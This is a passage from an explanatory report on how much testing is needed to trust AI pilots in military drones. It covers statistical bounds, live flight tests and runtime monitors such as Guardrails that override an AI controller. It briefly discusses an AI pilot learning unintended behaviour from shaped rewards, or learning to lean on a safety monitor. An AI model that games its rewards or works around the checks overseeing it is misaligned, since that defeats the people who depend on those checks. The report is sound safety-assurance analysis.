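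A looser requirement makes sense for cheap uncrewed aircraft, since a crash doesn't kill a pilot, but the cost of replacing them limits how loose it can be. At one loss per 1,000 hours, a fleet flying 30,000 hours a year would lose 30 aircraft, a fifth of the fleet. At $30 million each, that would cost $900 million a year, which few air forces would accept in peacetime. One loss per 10,000 hours would mean losing about three aircraft and $90 million a year, which seems easier to defend, and the fleet could demonstrate that rate in a year.

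In a war, enemy fire might destroy far more aircraft than faults do, and officials might then accept one loss per 1,000 hours after all. The evidence needed would fall by 90% without any change to the aircraft.

The tolerated rate also has to differ between kinds of accident, because a drone that crashes in the desert costs money, while one that hits a crewed fighter can kill someone. If the Air Force tolerated one such collision per million hours, the fleet of 150 would need 100 years to demonstrate that rate. Testers would have to rely on something other than flying hours, such as strict separation of airspace or a simple monitor that overrides the AI pilot.

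Flight hours from the fleet of 150 can't support the original decision to field the aircraft, because the fleet will exist only after the Air Force has bought them and started flying them. Ten test aircraft would need 15 years to demonstrate a loss rate of one per 10,000 hours.

The Air Force could field the aircraft before it has all the evidence it needs, under tight restrictions that it relaxes as flight hours without a failure accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars. The developer deploys the cars in stages and, at each stage, calculates a cautious lower bound on the probability of getting through the next period without a failure. If the Air Force did something similar, verification would limit what the first aircraft may do more than it would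 delay their arrival.

### Software updates

The bound assumes that the aircraft doesn't change during the test. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim about a self-driving car only if the same version of the software drove them. Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental unit, would like a new version of the mission software the day after he criticises the old one. Even with four weeks between updates, 150 aircraft would fly only about 2,300 hours on each version. If every update restarted the count, the testers could at best show that the loss rate was below about one per 770 hours.

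If vendors keep the flight software separate and unchanged, it continues to accumulate failure-free hours through every update to the mission software, as long as the mission software can't interfere with it. The mission software's own count would still restart with each version.

Updates fix faults, so the newest version may be more reliable than the record of older versions suggests. Statistical models can estimate the improvement by extrapolating from the series of fixes. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. They estimated that reaching the ultrareliable target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A looser target would require far fewer fixes, but the model still assumes that no fix introduces a new fault, which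 is a risky assumption for a retrained network.

Suppose an aircraft crashes after 2,000 hours of testing and the engineers correct the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the crash, and assume the fix made no difference than to discard the record and start again from zero.

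### An enemy changes the conditions

A clean test record is evidence about how the software will behave in conditions like those of the test. In war, an opponent will look for conditions in which the software fails and create them as often as possible with jamming, decoys or unfamiliar tactics. A fault that appears once in 100,000 hours of testing over Nevada could appear on every sortie after an enemy finds it.

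Research on self-driving cars offers only limited help. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a method for applying evidence from one setting to another when the assessor believes the software will be at least as safe in the new one. The old evidence then increases confidence, but beyond some point, more of it adds little. That belief is hard to defend for a drone going from a training range to a war.

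Peacetime flight hours are direct evidence of whether the drones can train safely with crewed fighters, which they will do for most of their service lives. Those hours are much weaker evidence that the drones will fight well or pick the right targets under attack.

### The Bayesian reply

The zero-failure bound does not account for what engineers know about the aircraft before the test, which is usually a good deal. Bayesian statistics allows them to include that knowledge. They start with a prior, a probability that expresses their confidence before the test, and update it with the results.

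Suppose assessors have a prior confidence *θ* that the software has no fault that could cause a loss. To be cautious, they assume that if it does have one, the loss rate is right at the limit *r*, where an unacceptable aircraft is hardest to detect. After *T* hours without a software-caused loss, their confidence that the software is acceptable is

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*rT*))

If *θ* is 90%, assessors reach 95% confidence after about 0.75/*r* hours, a quarter of the usual test. To show a loss rate of one per 100,000 hours, the fleet of 150 would need two and a half years instead of ten. If *θ* is 50%, the test is almost as long as usual. If *θ* is 10%, it takes about 5.1/*r* hours, so sceptical assessors would need more evidence than the usual test provides.

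The danger is that a programme in a hurry will choose a high *θ*. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and unsupported assumptions can make it dangerously wrong. It recommends conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and then use the least favourable prior that fits them.

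A high prior could be reasonable for the flight software, because engineers can gather evidence that it has no serious faults by tracing its requirements, inspecting the code and measuring structural coverage. An AI pilot lacks most of that evidence, so its assessors would struggle to justify a prior of 90%. The Bayesian reply therefore shortens testing least for the AI pilot, which most needs a shorter test.

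### What evidence would settle the matter

The most useful missing facts are the rates of crashes, collisions with crewed aircraft and wrongful engagements that the Air Force will tolerate. Nobody can say how much testing is enough until officials choose a figure for each.

Outsiders would also need the hours and failures for each version of the software, since a total across dozens of versions could hide a bad one. Comparing simulated and real failures would show how far to trust the simulator. If the simulator predicted one near-collision per 1,000 sorties and the test jets had one per 50, simulated hours should count for very little as evidence of safety.

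The number of flight hours without a loss on the day the Air Force clears the first squadron would also help show whether verification set the pace. With 500 such hours, the testers could show only that the loss rate was below about one per 170 hours. If officials approved the aircraft on that record, they would be relying on other evidence or accepting the risk, and the aircraft would not have waited for statistical proof. If finished jets sat on the ramp while test aircraft flew the hours needed for that proof, verification would be setting the pace.

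## From simulated dogfights to AI-flown fighters

An AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. By autumn 2026, AI pilots had flown modified F-16s and a Swedish Gripen, and had used a real sensor to intercept another aircraft. These flights are the best public evidence of how long it takes to get learned software approved to fly a fighter. But they all had a human pilot on board who could take over, and it is hard to tell how much this sped up approval.

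### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. The trials prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme to put such software in real aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and the practice opponents.

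Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies. Work began at the end of September 2019. At the first trial that November, the AI pilots could barely fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. By the second trial, in January 2020, DARPA's pilots thought the flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed's entry and the simulator's rules. An AI pilot received data on both aircraft and set the stick, rudder and throttle of a simulated F-16 up to 50 times a second. Instead of firing bullets, an aircraft damaged its opponent for as long as the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a narrow cone extending from the attacker's nose. At a distance of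 *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, which falls from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight with no loser after five minutes was a draw.

This score alone is hard to learn from. A program that moves the controls at random will almost never point the aircraft's nose at the opponent, so it earns no points to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore added points for intermediate steps, such as reaching a good position. DeMay and colleagues warn that such points can encourage unintended behaviour. Lockheed trained one program to gain a controlling position, another to shoot cautiously and another to shoot aggressively. A fourth program switched between them during the fight.

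Heron Systems, a small company, won. It trained its AI pilot, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 other AI pilots, which differed in their rewards, network designs and how they controlled the aircraft. Heron says it used at least 4 billion training examples. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credits the league's variety for Falco's success against every kind of opponent. Heron also had to stop its AI pilots from dropping below the minimum altitude, which they had done in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials.

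In the final, Falco beat Lockheed's AI pilot by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger survived the first few passes only in the fifth fight, after he took it down towards the minimum altitude.

The simulator made Falco's job easier. Falco received its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every moment, which no real sensor provides. There were no missiles, and because of the damage cone, Heron didn't have to teach Falco when to fire. The simulator also left out the rules for training flights, which bar Air Force pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking gunshots from nearly head-on. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger said that following the rules had given him habits that the AI exploited.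 An air force could hardly use an AI pilot with these tactics in exercises with its own crews.

Some of the simplifications worked against the software. Falco kept to the g-forces a real F-16 can withstand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. It could not learn between fights, while Banger could change his tactics. Banger also sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so he felt none of the strain of hard turns.

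Five wins are a small sample. A program with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in twenty. A perfect score against one person can also be weak evidence of how a program will do against other opponents. Lockheed's AI pilot also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, yet in Lockheed's own evaluation it lost 57 of 300 fights against three simpler AI pilots from the same team. It started roughly a third of those fights at a disadvantage, which explains some of the losses. But the team also found that the performance of the pilot's component programs varied with the starting positions and the opponent.

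Tim Grayson, then a director at DARPA, told Aviation Week that dogfighting suited the trials because it is a "closed-world problem", which software can learn thoroughly. The physics of flight is well understood, and each fight involved only two aircraft. He thought machines were still a long way from handling the wider battle.

### Chinese experiments

Chinese researchers have published many simulated air-combat experiments, some of which Pope and colleagues survey. Yang and colleagues trained a program to choose from a fixed list of manoeuvres in a simulator they had built. Sun and colleagues used self-play, in which a program learns by fighting copies of itself, to train one that picks a basic manoeuvre and then adjusts it. Pope and colleagues considered most work in the field, Chinese or not, less realistic than the AlphaDogfight simulator, because the programs either chose from ready-made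 manoeuvres or flew in simplified physics.

The Chinese air force has pitted its pilots against AI opponents. In 2021 the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, reported that an AI pilot had shot down Fang Guoyu, an experienced flight leader, in a simulator. In March 2023 the South China Morning Post described a real-world dogfight between two small drones, one flown by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI-flown drone won in about 90 seconds. Huang Juntao, of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, led the team behind the test.

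The drone experiment shows that the Chinese team could move learned tactics from a simulator to a real aircraft, but a small drone is slow and cheap, and nobody was on board either aircraft. A person flying from the ground also has a poorer view of the fight than one in a cockpit. The experiment doesn't show how long the Chinese air force would take to approve an AI pilot for a full-size fighter.

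### The X-62A

DARPA had also planned to fly its AI pilots on small-scale aircraft first, but it skipped that step and went straight to the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said that going straight to the X-62A, which flies with a pilot on board, saved the programme a year or more, according to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

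The first AI flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Aviationist reported 12 flights, shared between ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory project on combat beyond visual range. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied AI pilots for the ACE flights. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron reported no major issues, though the AI pilots did not behave exactly as they had in simulation.

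Small differences like these are normal. A simulator only approximates the delay between a command and the movement of a control surface, for example, and a program trained with a slightly wrong delay may overcorrect in the air. Engineers can reduce the problem by randomly varying the simulator's physics during training, so that the program can't depend on one exact version. Pope and colleagues listed this technique, called domain randomisation, among the things Lockheed still had to do before deploying its AI pilot on real aircraft.

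In 2023 the X-62A fought real F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team increased the risk in stages, from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The first dogfight against a person took place less than a year after the AI pilots were installed. Across 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

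This was fast for military aviation, which had previously not allowed learned software to control flight at all. Senior officials were impressed. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

The ACE programme cost tens of millions of dollars and required hundreds of specialists, according to Air Force test pilot Gregory Search in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each team tested its AI pilot in software, then on the aircraft's computers on the ground, and only then in the air. One team from the Air Force and MIT went from training to live flight in six months, but this could take years. Search doubts that a process designed around one hand-built aircraft will suit a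 fleet of a thousand drone wingmen.

Search also points out that the AI pilot still had an unrealistic advantage. The opponent's aircraft transmitted its own data, so the AI did not have to find it with radar or cameras. The transmitted data amounted to fewer than 100 numbers at a time, while real sensors can produce megabits every second, much of it noise. The 2023 dogfights therefore tested whether an AI pilot could fly a real jet safely close to another one, but not whether it could locate an uncooperative enemy.

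### What 21 flights can show

The safety pilots' clean record in the dogfights sounds reassuring, but it can't show that the need for a takeover was rare. Suppose, generously, that all 21 flights counted as trials and none needed a takeover. If the chance of needing one was *p* on each flight, the chance of 21 clean flights was (1 − *p*)²¹. The zero-failure bound, here applied to flights instead of hours, is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

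*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13%

So the record is compatible with an AI pilot that needs rescuing on about one flight in eight. The team would have needed about 300 flights without a rescue to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%.

Even the 13% bound is too optimistic. The statement about takeovers covers only the dogfights, and some of the 21 flights probably had other purposes. If five of the 21 were dogfights, the bound would be 45%. The software also changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so no single version flew all 21.

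Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was "the problem to solve so we could start testing" AI in the air. The team wasn't trying to prove that the software was reliable. By Gray's standard the flights succeeded, because they showed that a test organisation could put learned software in control of a fighter, change it repeatedly and keep everyone safe.

### Missile evasion and a real sensor

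In February 2026 Lockheed announced that its own AI pilot had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres, in a project called Have Remy. Students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario and helped shape the training, which ran through billions of simulated missions within hours. They then flew more than 100 test points, The Aviationist reports. A test point is a single planned condition or manoeuvre, so one flight can cover many. The missiles were presumably simulated, since there were people aboard the aircraft.

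Lockheed says these flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that the AI pilot behaved in the air much as it had in the simulator. The company also fed flight data back into the simulator, and its engineers could send corrected software to the aircraft within hours. They tested monitoring software that measured how closely the AI pilot's flying matched its simulated performance. Lockheed's announcement gives no figure for that match, and the company sells AI pilots, so it has a commercial interest in describing the transfer as robust.

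Two months later, a test programme called HAVE HEAT addressed part of the weakness that Search had identified. The X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a T-38 jet trainer and passed its data to the AI pilot, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. The X-62A completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data, according to Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026).

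The engineers finished the ground testing within three months while preparing a parallel programme with another developer's AI pilot and a set of safety rules. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* presents this as evidence that the aircraft suits rapid experiments, which seems fair. By 2026 the school had three years' experience with learned software, and it could add a new sensor and a new AI pilot without starting again.

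The 27 intercepts are harder to interpret. The Air Force and Lockheed give the number completed but not the number attempted, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. The difficulty of the intercepts also depends on whether the T-38 flew straight or tried to escape. An intercept is also easier than a fight, because the target doesn't shoot back. HAVE HEAT showed that an AI pilot can use real sensor data, which is progress since 2023, but it did not show how the pilot would cope with decoys or a lost track.

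### The Gripen E, VENOM and combat beyond visual range

Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German company that develops military AI, made a similar advance in 2025. Saab announced that Helsing's AI pilot, Centaur, had flown a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the jet for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the safety pilot when to fire. The first two flights were against simulated opponents, and the third was against a real Gripen D.

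The Gripen E was designed for front-line service, unlike the X-62A, which is a one-off research aircraft. It also keeps its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so Saab could add an AI pilot without changing the flight-critical software. This supports the US Air Force's argument for separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy. But these flights also had a human pilot on board, and there were only three of them.

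The United States has started to do the same with ordinary F-16s. In the VENOM programme, the Air Force and DARPA are converting F-16s into test aircraft for AI pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the first flights under AI control were under way. The conversion kit doesn't change the jet's core software, and the pilot in the cockpit can use a switch to move between human and AI control. The flights came two years after the modifications began (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

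Preparing a new AI pilot for the X-62A took a few months, while preparing the first VENOM aircraft took two years, so the supply of test aircraft may now limit progress more than the approval of each new piece of software. Demand for flights also suggests a shortage. The Test Pilot School held a symposium in August 2026 to find three research scenarios for the X-62A in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If developers have to wait for a test aircraft, this delays verification, but the Air Force could shorten the delay by buying more aircraft, without relaxing any standard.

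The VENOM aircraft will mainly serve another DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which covers multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range had become routine by the autumn of 2026, and longer-range combat was the next step. AIR had reached single-aircraft flights by then. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported in August that DARPA planned to expand to several aircraft over the following 12 to 24 months.

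Combat beyond visual range is less violent than a dogfight but harder to simulate. The aircraft may be tens of kilometres apart, and each side has to infer the other's position and intentions from radar, infrared and radio signals. Search lists some ways those signals mislead: warning receivers report threats that don't exist, infrared sensors lose aircraft that contrast too little with the sky, and radars can confuse ranges and speeds. In a dogfight simulator, engineers mainly have to get the aerodynamics right. For longer-range combat, they also have to model the sensors, the jamming, the missiles and the enemy's tactics, and an enemy will try to keep the last three secret.

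Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's AIR programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern war. AIR is supposed to help answer them, but it may not do so before the Air Force chooses the drone wingman's main mission software in summer 2027. On DARPA's schedule, AIR's move to several aircraft would finish between August 2027 and August 2028.

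The table lists the live tests whose flight counts are public. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of needed takeovers, generously assuming that no flight needed one and that every flight used the same software.

| Test | Opponent | Flights | Upper bound per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated | 12 | 22% |
| X-62A, 2023 | Crewed F-16 in the dogfights | 21 | 13% |
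| Gripen E, 2025 | Simulated, then a Gripen D | 3 | 63% |
| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 trainer | 8 | 31% |

Adding the flights together would give a lower bound, but it wouldn't mean much, because they involved different AI pilots doing different tasks.

### Cleared quickly, or cleared with a pilot aboard

An optimist would conclude from this record that learned software can win approval for flight quickly. The X-62A team went from installation to dogfights in under a year. Lockheed's engineers revised an AI pilot within hours, and the ground tests for HAVE HEAT took three months. Safety pilots could have taken over during the dogfights but never needed to.

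A more cautious explanation is that officials approved these flights quickly because there was a pilot on board, and a simple calculation supports this. If an AI pilot makes a dangerous mistake on a fraction *p* of flights, and the safety pilot fails to recover from a fraction *q* of those mistakes, the chance of losing the aircraft is *p* × *q* per flight. With the 13% upper bound for *p* and an assumed *q* of 1%, the chance of a loss is at most 0.13%, or about one in 750 flights. Without the safety pilot, *q* is 1, and we can only conclude from the same evidence that the chance of a loss is below 13%.

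Officials who approved the X-62A therefore mainly needed to know that the safety pilot could disengage the AI pilot and recover the aircraft, which testers can establish with ordinary methods. The approval was quick because it required little evidence about the AI pilot itself.

The protection a safety pilot provides also has limits. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving a pilot who noticed a mistake at that point almost no time to correct it. The team must have relied on other precautions too, such as planning each pass carefully and building up gradually from defensive manoeuvres. Some of those would carry over to an aircraft with nobody on board, which supports the optimist's case.

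AI pilots have also flown aircraft with nobody aboard. Test teams at Eglin fly them on XQ-58 drones, and the drone wingman prototypes have flown with mission software from several companies, although some of that may be conventional code. Officials have therefore approved learned software for some flights without a person in the cockpit who could take over. But testers can limit the losses from a crash to money and time by keeping people away from an uncrewed prototype.

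I think the record best supports a broader version of the cautious reading, that officials approve learned software quickly when something else, such as a safety pilot or empty airspace, limits the harm the software can do. A drone wingman in a squadron would often have neither safeguard, since it would fly uncrewed alongside friendly crews, possibly with live missiles. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) seems to have had a similar distinction in mind. Its *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* quotes Chris Ristich, one of the laboratory's directors, describing the X-62A as a way to "rapidly explore" AI behaviour, with uncrewed flights "for final validation".

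The most direct test of the readings would be to take an AI pilot that has flown with a safety pilot, freeze it, and ask for approval to fly the same manoeuvres near crewed aircraft with nobody on board. The Air Force already converts old F-16s into uncrewed targets, the QF-16s, so it could use nearly the same airframe. If approval took another few months and allowed similar distances between the aircraft, the optimist would be right. If it took years, or if officials insisted on several miles of separation, the safety pilot was the main reason the earlier flights were approved so quickly and flown so close.

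The VENOM fleet could provide better numbers before then. If five jets each flew twice a week with one frozen version of the AI pilot, they would complete 300 flights in 30 weeks. The Air Force would need to log every takeover and replay each one in a simulator to see whether the AI pilot would have recovered unaided. If none of the 300 flights needed a takeover, the upper bound would fall to 1%. That is still far too high for a fleet of drones, but it would be more useful than any figure now public. If pilots had to step in on one flight in ten, then the clean record of 2023 clearly owed a lot to the small number of flights.

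Neither test would show whether the AI pilot can fight an enemy who is trying to fool it. To find out, AIR's testers would need opponents who are free to jam, hide and invent tactics, and an AI pilot that detects them only through its own sensors. They should also record the simulator's predictions before each flight. If those predictions proved accurate against opponents the developers had never seen, the Air Force could replace many real fights with simulated ones, which would make verification much faster. If they proved wrong, the software could need more test flights each time an enemy adopted a new tactic.

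## Runtime limits on an AI pilot

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted program monitors a complex controller in flight and overrides it before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. A drone wingman has no safety pilot, but this second program could do part of that job. If it works, testers have less to prove about the AI pilot itself.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force already lets a monitor of this kind overrule human pilots. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, though Defence Blog notes that there is an override.

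Auto GCAS prevents crashes in which pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they have blacked out, lost their bearings or fixed their attention on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. That would be about 74% of all F-16 fatalities.

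Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved so far, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. According to Popular Science, two of the F-16 pilots had passed out from high g-forces over the Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up. This is a good record, but to work out a failure rate, outsiders would also need to know how often the system acted too late or not at all.

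Auto GCAS took a long time to reach squadrons. Engineers tried automatic recoveries on a research F-16 in the 1980s, and a paper on the system's design and flight tests appeared in 2011. DefenceTalk reported that the Air Force expected to have it on about 640 F-16s by spring 2014, but the retrofit only began that September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-35 received the system in 2019. A version that also prevents collisions between aircraft has taken longer. Years after the F-16 retrofit began, the Air Force Research Laboratory was describing it as close to entering service.

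Air Combat Command says Auto GCAS should activate only when it has to, and this design requirement probably explains some of the delay. A monitor that pulls up too early would ruin a low-level attack, and pilots would soon switch it off. Testers therefore had to show that the system acts in time and doesn't act needlessly.

A monitor would have to intervene much more often with an AI pilot than with a human one. Human pilots almost never mean to fly at the ground, and Auto GCAS has saved roughly one F-16 a year across a fleet of hundreds. An AI pilot might need correcting on every sortie, particularly if it trained with the monitor switched on and learned that diving at the ground carried no penalty.

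### How a monitor overrides an AI pilot

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. They wanted a monitor because they thought that proving the network safe by traditional means might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The monitor works in a loop:

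1. The AI pilot proposes a command, such as a roll to the left.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and predicts what the command would do.
3. If the aircraft would stay within its limits and could still recover afterwards, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise the monitor alters the command or substitutes a prepared manoeuvre, such as a turn away.
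5. When the AI pilot's commands are safe again, the monitor lets them through.

The third step includes recovery because an aircraft can be within its limits but already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman exactly at the minimum distance from its leader and closing too fast to stop.

Auto GCAS is a switching monitor, which takes over completely, flies its manoeuvre and then gives control back. Hobbs and colleagues preferred a filter, which makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft safe. Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a number *h* that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, together with a rule about how fast it may fall:

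d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that shrinks to zero as *h* does. Suppose *h* is the height above a minimum altitude and α(*h*) = 0.1*h* per second. At 1,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and at 100 feet above it, at no more than 10 feet per second. The permitted rate falls to zero at the minimum, so the aircraft can approach it but never cross it.

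A real jet can pull up only so hard, so it may be unable to slow its descent as fast as the rule requires. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) simulated a filter that kept an aircraft inside a boundary while avoiding other aircraft. But the paper's formal guarantee did not cover limits on how hard the aircraft could manoeuvre.

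### The Guardrails method

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) deal with those limits in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* by basing the plan on a manoeuvre the jet can fly. Their monitor, Guardrails, needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a safety function and a backup controller.

The safety function *h*(*x*) takes the aircraft's state *x*, which includes its position, height and attitude, and gives a number that is negative if the aircraft has broken a limit. For an altitude floor, *h* is the height above the floor. If there are several limits, *h* is the smallest of their values.

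The backup controller is a fixed program that flies the aircraft to safety. In the paper, it turns the jet 180 degrees at a constant altitude to take it away from a boundary.

The implicit safe set contains every state from which the backup controller could bring the aircraft to safety without breaking a limit on the way. Nobody has to write this set down. The computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state for the next *T* seconds and finds the smallest margin:

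*h*ᵢ(*x*) = min{ *h*_b(*x*_T), the lowest value of *h* between now and *T* }

Here *x*_T is the predicted state after *T* seconds, and *h*_b is zero or more if the backup controller can safely hold the aircraft in that state. If *h*ᵢ is zero or more, the aircraft is in the safe set.

Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*ᵢ))

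The blending parameter λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup controller takes over completely. The designers choose β, which sets how near the limit the aircraft gets before Guardrails has much effect.

Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the safe set and behaves as the model predicts will never leave it. At the edge of the set, λ is 1, so the aircraft is being flown by the backup controller, which by definition can keep it safe from there.

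### A dive towards the floor

The team used a floor of 18,700 feet in its tests. As a simple example, suppose the jet is diving at 200 feet per second and the backup manoeuvre is a straight pull-up that slows the descent by 20 feet per second every second. The jet takes 10 seconds to level off and loses 200²/(2 × 20) = 1,000 feet of altitude. It can then stay level, so *h*ᵢ is its current height above the floor minus 1,000 feet.

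The table shows what happens with β = 0.005 per foot if the AI pilot keeps asking to hold the dive.

| Height (ft) | Above the floor, *h* (ft) | Margin, *h*ᵢ (ft) | λ | Slowing of the descent (ft/s per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,700 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 1,300 | 300 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 19,800 | 1,100 | 100 | 0.61 | 12.1 |
| 19,700 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |

Each row assumes that the jet is still diving at 200 feet per second. In practice, the partial pull-up would already have slowed the dive by the time the jet reached 19,800 feet. If the jet were flying level at 19,700 feet, its margin would be 1,000 feet and λ would be less than 0.01, so the AI pilot would have nearly full control at a height where it has none in the dive.

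### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues flew Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the AI dogfights, in September 2024. They completed 14 scenarios in five flights. A human pilot, not an AI, gave the commands and tried to break the limits.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend below a floor, and the jet stayed between them. In another, the pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary, and guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, but the jet did not cross. A ten-minute test combined the boundary, the floor and a limit on g-force, and the pilot repeatedly tried to breach them.

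The jet never broke an altitude limit or crossed a boundary, but it exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded g-force, but the jet briefly overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The team says an extra margin would prevent this.

The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, and the jet lost speed quickly in some tests. In a fight, these problems would leave an AI pilot with less usable airspace and energy.

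Fourteen successes and no failures can't show high reliability by themselves, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failing in a similar scenario is still 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19%. The proof is much stronger evidence, and the flights mainly help show that the real jet is enough like the model for the proof to apply.

The use of a human pilot matters less than it might seem, because the proof assumes very little about who gives the commands, and a test pilot who is trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty AI. However, the proof assumes that a tiny change in the aircraft's state won't make the command jump. An AI pilot that switches between several smaller programs, as Lockheed's did in the AlphaDogfight Trials, might break that assumption. A flight with an AI pilot trained to attack the limits would be a useful next test.

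The X-62A also had what Hobbs and colleagues call "safety trips", which would switch off an experimental program and restore normal F-16 handling if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions. The pilot could take over too, and did so at the end of one Guardrails test.

### What the guarantee leaves open

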